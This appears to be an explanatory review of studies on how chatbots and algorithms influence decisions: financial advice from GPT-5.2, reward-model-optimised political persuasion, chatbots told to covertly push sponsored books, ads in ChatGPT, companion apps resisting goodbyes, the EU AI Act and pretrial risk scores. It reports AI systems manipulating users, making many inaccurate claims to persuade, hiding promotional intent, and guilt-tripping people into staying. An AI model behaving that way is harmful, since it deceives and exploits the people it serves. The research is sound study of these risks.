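Some of these weaknesses came from the prompts. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, quotes a typical prompt: "Where should I invest starting with $50 and consistently adding $25 a month after?" The researchers also tried an "academic" prompt with full financial details, assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and an instruction to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, the advice relied less on rules of thumb and recommended smaller spending cuts after a job loss. The discount factor fell to 0.990, but the advice still lacked rebalancing.

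To see who gained most from the advice, the researchers repeated the simulation with prompts from different groups while keeping the random events the same.

| Prompts written by | Compared with | Wealth at age 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made a mistake on a financial literacy test | People who made none | 4.1% lower | Fewer shares |
| People who had not recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | 5.7% lower | Less saving |
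| Women | Men | 4.1% lower | Fewer shares |

Advice that leaves someone with less money is not necessarily worse. Shares earn more on average but carry more risk, so someone who asks for safe investments may reasonably end up with less.

The advice women received also depended on their stated gender, not only on what they asked. The researchers took prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". In a single year, a woman's prompt with a female label led to a share allocation 1.50 percentage points lower than a man's prompt with a male label. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for 0.96 points, and the label accounted for the other 0.54.

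Asking the same question again could change the answer by more than this. When the researchers submitted identical prompts five times, the recommended proportion of shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation). This random variation tends to average out over many years, but a consistent difference between groups accumulates.

### What differs between conflicts and money

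Someone in a dispute usually has a position to defend, and the chatbot cannot ask the other person what happened. Many of the financial prompts were open questions with no plan for the model to endorse, so good answers to them do not show that a chatbot would resist a user determined to put everything into one company's shares. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated a leaning, and the chatbot's information still moved them away from it on average. But much of that information was about the rules and likely results of a task, which a chatbot can explain without hearing from anyone else.

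The models and their instructions also differed. In the conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues told the chatbot to affirm or criticise. Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 no such instruction, and OpenAI had by then begun to penalise sycophancy in training. Nobody has run both tests on the same current model, so these differences could explain part of the contrast.

The financial study simulated people who followed every recommendation for 68 years, so it doesn't measure what happens when real people receive the advice. The UK trial suggests that many people act on a chatbot's advice, but it covered only a few weeks after one conversation, and people who say they followed the advice may have followed only the easy part. For example, GPT-5.2's advice to the 26-year-old included investing automatically every payday and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account for fun, and someone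 who opened only the fun account could truthfully report having followed the advice.

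## Chatbots optimised to persuade and to sell

Nobody told GPT-5.2 to favour a particular investment in the financial simulation, but a political campaign or a shop would have a preferred answer and could train or instruct a chatbot to persuade people to accept it. The user's decision then becomes the objective, and the developer measures whether people change their minds, choose a product or stay in the conversation. Such a chatbot could do everything its developer wanted and still leave people worse off, because its objective need not include their interests.

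### Training a chatbot to change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest test of this kind. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated how far they agreed with a political opinion on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and 707 issues balanced between left and right. They measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

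GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written message. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

To optimise for persuasion directly, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations as a reward model. It worked like a preference model but predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They then used it for best-of-N sampling, choosing each of the chatbot's replies from at least 12 candidates (20 in the last experiment).

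This helps more when the candidates differ more. Suppose their true effects follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. On average, the best of 12 will be about 1.63s above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.87s above it. If the reward model's predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true effects, the average gain from picking the candidate it scores highest out of 12 is 1.63ρs. Halving the variation between candidates would halve the gain, while going from 12 candidates to 20 would raise it by only 15%.

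The table compares the reward model with the other methods.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models trained for general conversation | +2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | +0.63 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 |
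| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the user | +0.43 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained less, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike.

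Tailoring political messages to each voter, a common worry about chatbots, did surprisingly little to make the messages more persuasive. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation, some of which used age, gender and party as well as the person's own explanation of their view, and none added more than 1 point. Psychological techniques also had disappointing results. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's values, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

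A developer's ordinary training choices can matter more than any of these methods. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although they were about the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues predict from the trend across models that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.19 points.

### More claims and more errors

Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

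Across all conversations, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.22 points in the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. The chatbot would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average condition, so each conversation would contain between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

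The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to remove them without making the model much less persuasive. However, training that rewards only changes of opinion does not penalise errors.

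Persuasion through facts can also leave people better informed. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. As in the UK experiments, the researchers chose which side the chatbot argued, but here the evidence supported that side, while the UK experiments used questions on which reasonable people disagree.

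Hackenburg and colleagues thought that AI's ability to produce facts almost instantly might let it surpass even the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now does in written conversation. The human persuaders in the paper's first study included elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions.

Neither result shows how many votes a chatbot could change. Someone who agrees a few points more strongly with a policy may still vote for the same party, and more than half of the measured effect had gone after a month. The UK participants were also paid to take part. They seem to have found the discussion interesting, since they averaged seven exchanges and could have stopped after two. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled arguments about politics with a chatbot in their own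 time. People do already ask chatbots what to buy.

### A chatbot that recommends sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured people's choices rather than their stated opinions. The researchers asked 2,012 US readers of eBooks to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They had randomly designated one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, which most participants did not know.

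Some people used an ordinary search page, which put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One version of the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. Three others had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. One of these three showed "Sponsored" labels and came with a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. Another had instructions to hide from people that it was trying to persuade them.

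Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
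| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference on its own, so nearly all of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. All five models followed that instruction about equally well.

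Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, but most of those who did could say which books it had favoured. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions made it both harder to detect and less persuasive, because it described the other books more fully and tailored its praise less.

The models almost always praised sponsored books more warmly, and their descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. A shopper who checks the praise for accuracy would miss this, since outright false claims were rare. People also chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot tailored its pitch to them, which seems to conflict with the political experiments. This may be because someone looking for a book has just told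 the chatbot what they enjoy, which is more useful for tailoring a pitch than a voter's age or party. The models chose their own techniques, however, so these correlations may not be causal.

### Whether the shoppers lost anything

Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in place of the book they had chosen. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had really convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

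But this test can miss a loss. Suppose a sponsored book is worth $3 to someone and the book they would otherwise have found is worth $5. They would refuse the $1 for either book, even though the chatbot has led them to one worth $2 less to them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) therefore concludes only that there was no significant decline in this one measure. Most participants also preferred $1 to a book with an average price of $7.40, so few can have been strongly attached to their choice.

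After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, they repeated the offer. The share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again.

The books were also free and all roughly matched what the person had asked for, so a poor choice did little harm. People might resist more when buying a laptop with their own money. But a real advertiser would pay to promote products to the people most likely to want them, which the researchers think could make persuasion stronger.

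### Labels, warnings and better questions

With labels and a warning, the share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so labels might have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to confirm. The comparison is also a little less secure because the labelled version ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants. More than half of the people who saw the labels still chose a promoted book. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label identifies the product as promoted but does not reveal that the description beside it, or the faint praise for its rivals, is part of the promotion.

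A more direct disclosure may do better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its influence. The experiment compared this disclosure with a label that only identified the chatbot as AI and with no label at all. The AI label added little information, since 98% of people who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. About a fifth of those who received the disclosure of intent did not recall it correctly afterwards. The result differs from that for warnings about sycophancy, which did not reduce a chatbot's influence. One possible reason is that a warning about persuasion alerts people to a specific motive, whereas many people in a conflict want the chatbot to agree with them.

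Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites a test of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative after a gentle instruction from the operator. It then tried short requests that a user could add, such as asking for a table. The most effective request made sponsored recommendations 47 times less common in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. Putting the options side by side probably makes it harder for a model to leave out a cheaper flight or its price. However, the test measured recommendations, not purchases, and users have to think of making the request.

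A table would not help if the chatbot had already steered the user's criteria. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* examines this possibility with simulated shoppers. An assistant that asks a camera buyer about image quality but never about weight could recommend a heavy sponsored camera that fits every preference the buyer mentioned.

### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode

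OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. It promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would be labelled, would be separate from answers and would not influence them. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* sets out the rules for ads. Adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see an ad below a reply. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can remove them by accepting lower usage limits. OpenAI does not place ads near conversations about health, mental health or politics. It chooses ads using the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, past chats and ChatGPT's memory of them. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks, but not the conversations.

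EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One system writes the reply, while another turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and uses a language model to shortlist them. If OpenAI's description is accurate, these ads are closer to the neutral chatbot in the book experiment, which listed sponsored books first, than to the one that persuaded 61% of people to choose them. Outsiders cannot easily check whether commercial goals affect the training of the system that writes replies.

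OpenAI optimises which ads ChatGPT shows. In February, it said that when several advertisers were eligible, it would show first the ad most relevant to the chat. Its help page now says that it also considers advertisers' bids. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in most campaigns, advertisers pay per click or use "outcome-optimized" bidding, which aims for results such as purchases. It says ChatGPT helps people frame a decision and compare alternatives, and presents this as an opportunity for advertisers.

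OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that people rarely dismissed the ads. It did not publish the measures, and people may leave an ad on the screen because they have not noticed it. In the book experiment, hardly anyone noticed that the search page favoured some books.

OpenAI is also testing a format that brings persuasion into the conversation. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, introduces Sponsored Agents, which let people who click a business's ad talk to a chatbot the business sponsors. Choi (2026), in a Korean report for iNews24, explains that OpenAI labels these chats as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversations. Someone who clicks on a shoe company's ad presumably expects its agent to favour its shoes, so this is more transparent than the hidden promotion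 in the book experiment, although that experiment also included a labelled chatbot that was open about promoting products.

Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that in October Google extended them to ten more countries, with labels, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, adds that US advertisers cannot opt out of these follow-up ads. Google is also testing discounts for shoppers who seem ready to buy, according to Adegbola (2026), in *Google Ads tests new Direct Offer asset for AI Mode promotions*.

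*ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private* reports that Anthropic has instead decided to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. This removes only one commercial motive, because a company without advertisers still benefits when people use its product and renew their subscriptions.

### Companion apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many of these apps make money from subscriptions, advertising or extras, so they benefit when people keep talking. The user's decision is when to stop. A user who types "goodbye" directly states a wish to stop, which someone scrolling through a feed rarely does.

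*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps responded to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
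| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% for the first five apps and 31.2% with Flourish included. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others hinted at something interesting to come, claimed to need the user, or described physically holding them back.

Flourish is a well-being app run by a company with a legal commitment to public benefit. The researchers attribute its different behaviour to its purpose, but the comparison cannot establish this because the apps differ in many other ways. The audit also does not show that any company trained its companions to behave this way. Users create many of the characters on some apps, and a model that plays a clingy partner may be imitating fiction.

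To measure how manipulative messages affect people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
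| Claimed to need the user | 42 | 0.93 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Hinted at one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |

The researchers' headline figure, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The time people stayed rose at most about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. That is little for one conversation, but a regular user might say goodbye every day.

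Curiosity explained much of the effect when a chatbot hinted that it had more to say. Anger explained part of the increase in messages, and enjoyment explained none of it. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. A system that measures engagement by counting messages would include all of these messages.

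In a final experiment, the same tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to criticise it to others. Needy and coercive messages provoked these reactions most strongly. A company that judged success by how many customers remained after a year might therefore drop these messages even if it did not care about users' welfare. But the most effective tactic in the earlier experiment was the hint, which annoyed few people, so the company would have less long-term commercial reason to drop it.

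### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative uses of AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
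- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company does not have to intend the harm; the effect of its techniques is enough. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

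The chatbot that secretly promoted books might well meet the first three conditions, but an unwanted eBook is hardly a significant harm. The same techniques could break the law if they led someone to take out a ruinous loan. It is less clear how the ban applies to small losses spread over millions of shoppers, or to a companion app that keeps a lonely teenager talking for a few more minutes every night.

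Outside an experiment, it is hard to prove that a technique changed a decision. The persuasive chatbot led 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book than the neutral chatbot did. Another 27 would probably have chosen one anyway, and nobody could reliably tell the two groups apart from records of individual conversations. A regulator would need the company's instructions to the model and the company's test results.

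Under the Act's introductory text, common and legitimate advertising practices are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with other laws. The European Commission's guidelines likewise exclude lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and leaves people free to decide. A chatbot that argues for a political party with accurate information would therefore normally be legal, however effective it was. The law is less clear about a chatbot that persuades people with many partly false claims, because the errors may not be deliberate and a changed opinion is not obviously a significant harm.

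EU consumer law covers some commercial cases that fall outside the ban. It prohibits businesses from presenting paid promotion as neutral information, even if doing so causes no significant harm. A seller can usually comply by clearly disclosing the promotion, so the law would have permitted the labelled chatbot whose sponsored books 55.5% of people chose.

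## Risk scores in court and the wording of predictions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the person can go home before trial, and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated prediction of whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. Somebody chooses whether the judge sees this as a probability, a score out of six or a recommendation. That choice can change decisions even when the prediction stays the same and the tool, unlike a sponsored chatbot, isn't designed to sell anything.

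### From points to a recommendation

MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* describes one such tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA uses nine factors from a person's history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and also flags a raised risk of violent crime.

The calculation of a risk score starts with points for nine factors. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), these are mostly prior convictions and missed court dates, along with age, and their weights come from past data. Race and gender are not among them. The total leaves out everything else, such as a new job. A person who once forgot a court date also gets the same points for missing it as one who fled.

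The totals then become two scores from 1 to 6 and a yes-or-no flag for violence. A judge who sees a 5 does not learn what probability it represents, or how much that differs from the probability for a 4. The difference can be small. In Dane County, Wisconsin, people with high scores for missed court dates missed only slightly more dates than people with low scores.

Finally, a formula called the Decision Making Framework combines the scores with state law, local policy, the county's resources and its tolerance of risk. The result is a recommendation, which the judge can follow or ignore. This step hides a value judgement. Suppose one county thinks that wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad as wrongly detaining them. By the same reasoning as for the 1% pneumonia threshold, it should recommend detention whenever the risk is above 20% (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A county that considers the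 two mistakes equally bad should use 50%. The same person, with a 30% risk, would get opposite recommendations in the two counties. (These numbers are invented.)

### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County tested the PSA before adopting it fully. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a judicial officer called a commissioner saw the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The commissioner could release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or set cash bail, which the person had to deposit before going free. The researchers followed each case for two years.

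The recommendations had a moderate effect on decisions. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the PSA, compared with 58% without it. A rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%, made up for most of that drop.

But the outcomes did not improve. A new crime occurred before the case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

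In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used interim data from the same trial to test whether the PSA made the decisions more accurate. Their table of decisions, rearranged here, covers 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it.

| Recommendation and decision | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
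| PSA cash bail, commissioner signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing judges the PSA raised the share of their decisions that agreed with it from 69.9% to 75.5%. The share of people given cash bail hardly changed (25.2% and 25.6%), so the tool mainly affected which people were given cash bail.

Judging accuracy is harder, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Randomisation still makes it possible to compare the number of needless cash bail decisions in each group. Suppose each group has 100 people, and the same unknown number, N, would behave well on a signature bond. If 60 people in the first group receive a signature bond and behave well, the commissioner has set cash bail needlessly for N − 60. If 63 people in the second group do, the number is N − 63, which is three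 fewer whatever N is. The method assumes that the PSA affects people's behaviour only through the commissioner's decision. Defence lawyers also saw the PSA in those hearings, so a client could in principle have heard about it.

With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change the commissioner's error rate. Following the PSA automatically would have led to significantly more errors for missed court dates and violent crime than leaving decisions to the commissioner, and would have set cash bail for more people who did not need it. In the same 2024 analysis, a large language model also did worse than the commissioner.

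Griffin and colleagues offer two best guesses to explain the lack of effect on outcomes. One is that the PSA was poor at separating high-risk people from low-risk people in Dane County. The other is that bail itself did little. They estimate that the bail decision would change the behaviour of only about 5% of people, while the rest would behave well or badly either way. If so, the PSA estimated the wrong quantity for this decision. A judge setting bail needs to know how much bail would reduce a person's risk, which could be very little even when the risk is high.

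*Triage Score* (2026) addresses this problem using data from a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah. It evaluates and redesigns the tool according to what would happen under each decision the judge could make. It also uses generative AI to account for the written police statements that judges read, because two people with the same PSA scores may have done very different things.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, without waiting for the trial's outcomes.

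Results were more encouraging in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted the PSA in June 2014. Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release* summarises MDRC's study of more than 60,000 cases. More people were released before trial without paying bail, and neither missed court dates nor new crimes increased. However, the county also trained its judges and changed its release policies, so the study cannot show how much the tool contributed.

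Results could also depend on who the judges are. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate a trial with several judges and examined how their individual biases would change the measured effect of the same tool.

### Judges in Virginia and Kentucky

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that earlier research on such tools mostly relied on comparisons without randomisation, such as between cases on either side of a score cut-off or between courts that adopted a tool at different times. The best-known examples come from Virginia and Kentucky.

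In Virginia, judges received risk scores when sentencing people for certain nonviolent crimes. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2022), found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool tended to rate as high-risk. Their leniency was not necessarily a mistake, since the tool predicted only reoffending and courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

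Alex Albright's research on Kentucky separates the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Judges there received explicit recommendations in some cases but not in others, and lenient recommendations made lenient bail decisions more common. One explanation is that judges face less blame if a released person commits a crime, because they can point out that the tool recommended release.

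### When departing from a recommendation is costly

PBS Wisconsin describes a Dane County hearing for a man who was accused of attacking his fiancée and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash bail. The court official called the decision "a close call" and chose a signature bond, saying he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The official may have learned something from the tool or treated its recommendation as the default.

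McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model both effects. They cite Albright's work as evidence that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. In their model, detaining someone who would have behaved well costs c₁, and releasing someone who goes on to miss court or commit a crime costs c₂. A judge who cares only about these costs should detain a person when the probability of a bad outcome is above

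c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

Now suppose the algorithm recommends detention. A judge who releases the person anyway, and turns out to be wrong, also suffers a personal cost, Δ, such as criticism in the press. The threshold falls to

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ).

If all three costs are 1, it falls from 50% to 33%, so the recommendation has made the judge stricter even though the person's risk is the same.

A judge who departs from a recommendation to release may face a similar penalty, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be smaller. Nobody sees how a detained person would have behaved outside jail, so a needless detention is rarely discovered. They also suggest a psychological reason for the extra penalty. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and they can measure both against a recommendation.

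In one example, the problem remains even when the judge has all the algorithm's information. The algorithm and the judge each have a private signal between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the true probability of a bad outcome is the average of the two. The algorithm's signal might summarise thousands of past cases, while the judge's comes from talking to the defendant.

Suppose the algorithm's signal is 0.6 and the judge's is 0.2. The algorithm doesn't have the judge's signal, so it uses the average value, 0.5, and reports a risk of 55%. The judge can infer the algorithm's signal from this figure and combine it with their own to get the true risk of 40%, which makes release the better choice. But 55% looks like advice to detain, and this changes the consequences of the decision for the judge personally.

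| Choice | Expected cost to society | Expected cost as the judge sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8 |
| Detain | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

The judge detains the person, despite believing that they would probably behave well.

With these costs, the same thing happens in one case in nine. A judge without the algorithm would make 37.5 mistakes per 100 cases. A judge who used its information without fear of departing from it would make 33.3, and the fearful judge makes 34.9. The algorithm still helps, but the fear of departing from it removes more than a third of the benefit. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings, any recommendation at all can make decisions worse than having none.

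Two remedies follow from their model. If judges are too reluctant to overrule a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often, even in some cases where it would detain the defendant if it decided alone. It could also withhold its score in borderline cases. The judge would lose some information but would not feel pushed in either direction, and the benefit outweighs the loss if scores are withheld only in a narrow enough band around the cut-off.

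### Recommendations designed around people's mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tested a related idea with 1,083 online participants, who each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Either the job or the personality type, used perfectly on its own, was enough to get 76% of decisions right.

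The algorithm that was most accurate on its own recommended rejecting applicants with personality type A and hiring everyone else. A second algorithm also recommended rejecting type E, which was worse advice for type E as a whole but better advice for the sales and communications applicants among them. The researchers expected participants to hire the engineers whatever the algorithm recommended, so they designed the second algorithm for the jobs where people needed help. Two other algorithms made no recommendation for some personality types.

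| Algorithm | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate on its own | 76.2% |
| Designed for sales and communications | 81.6% |
| Most accurate, silent on some types | 78.8% |
| Designed for sales and communications, silent on some types | 80.1% |

Participants using the second algorithm departed from its recommendations more often than those using the most accurate one (25.6% of the time against 19.7%), yet made better decisions. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the last algorithm in the table, making one mistake in 25. But participants did no better with it than with the simpler version, perhaps because it was harder to understand. The benefits of the redesigned algorithms were clearest among people who correctly answered questions about how their algorithm worked.

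To design such an algorithm for a real workplace, McLaughlin and Spiess assume that in each case a person either follows the algorithm's recommendation or ignores it and decides alone. The recommendation matters only when the person would follow it. Employers seldom know in advance when people will do so, but they often have records of decisions made without an algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that people are more likely to follow a recommendation in cases they would otherwise get wrong. If so, developers should train the algorithm to find the cases where people tend to make mistakes and recommend the other choice. Its objective is then to correct the manager's errors rather than to predict which applicants will be good.

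The experiment was easier than a real workplace in that the researchers knew exactly how personality, job and ability were related, including the information that only the participants had.

### An instruction or a description

In court, a change in wording often comes with a change in information, so controlled experiments give clearer evidence about the effect of wording alone. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Hammaad Adam and colleagues asked clinicians and members of the public to read accounts of mental health emergencies and decide whether to send medical help or the police. A deliberately biased language model was more likely to suggest the police when the person in crisis was Black or Muslim.

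Some participants received the system's advice as an instruction to call the police or call for medical help. Others received the same judgement as a flag that described a risk of violence. Those who received instructions made biased decisions. Participants who received no advice showed no such bias, and those who saw the flag mostly kept to their own original judgement. The flag left them to decide whether a risk of violence called for the police.

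The language model is now very old, but that matters less than it would in a test of the model's abilities, because the experiment was about how people respond to wording. The result supports using descriptions when advice is biased, but not necessarily in every case, because people might also give too little weight to good advice worded as a description.

### Turning a score into a yes or no

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested a case where the advice was good. They asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or reject real loan applications whose outcomes were known. After a practice round, each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions. In one condition they had no AI help, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the applicant would repay on time. In the other three, they learned only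 whether that estimate was above or below a cut-off.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

People decided better with less information because specialists who saw the full score gave too much weight to their own reading of the application. The AI had already used everything in the application and much more, so the best strategy was to approve every applicant who scored above 50% and reject the rest, which would have been right 82% of the time. Suppose the AI gives someone a 55% chance of repaying and the specialist has doubts. The specialist may treat 55% as almost neutral and reject the loan. A message that the score is above 50% also covers applicants with scores of 80% or 90%, so it sounds more encouraging, and the specialist is more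 likely to approve.

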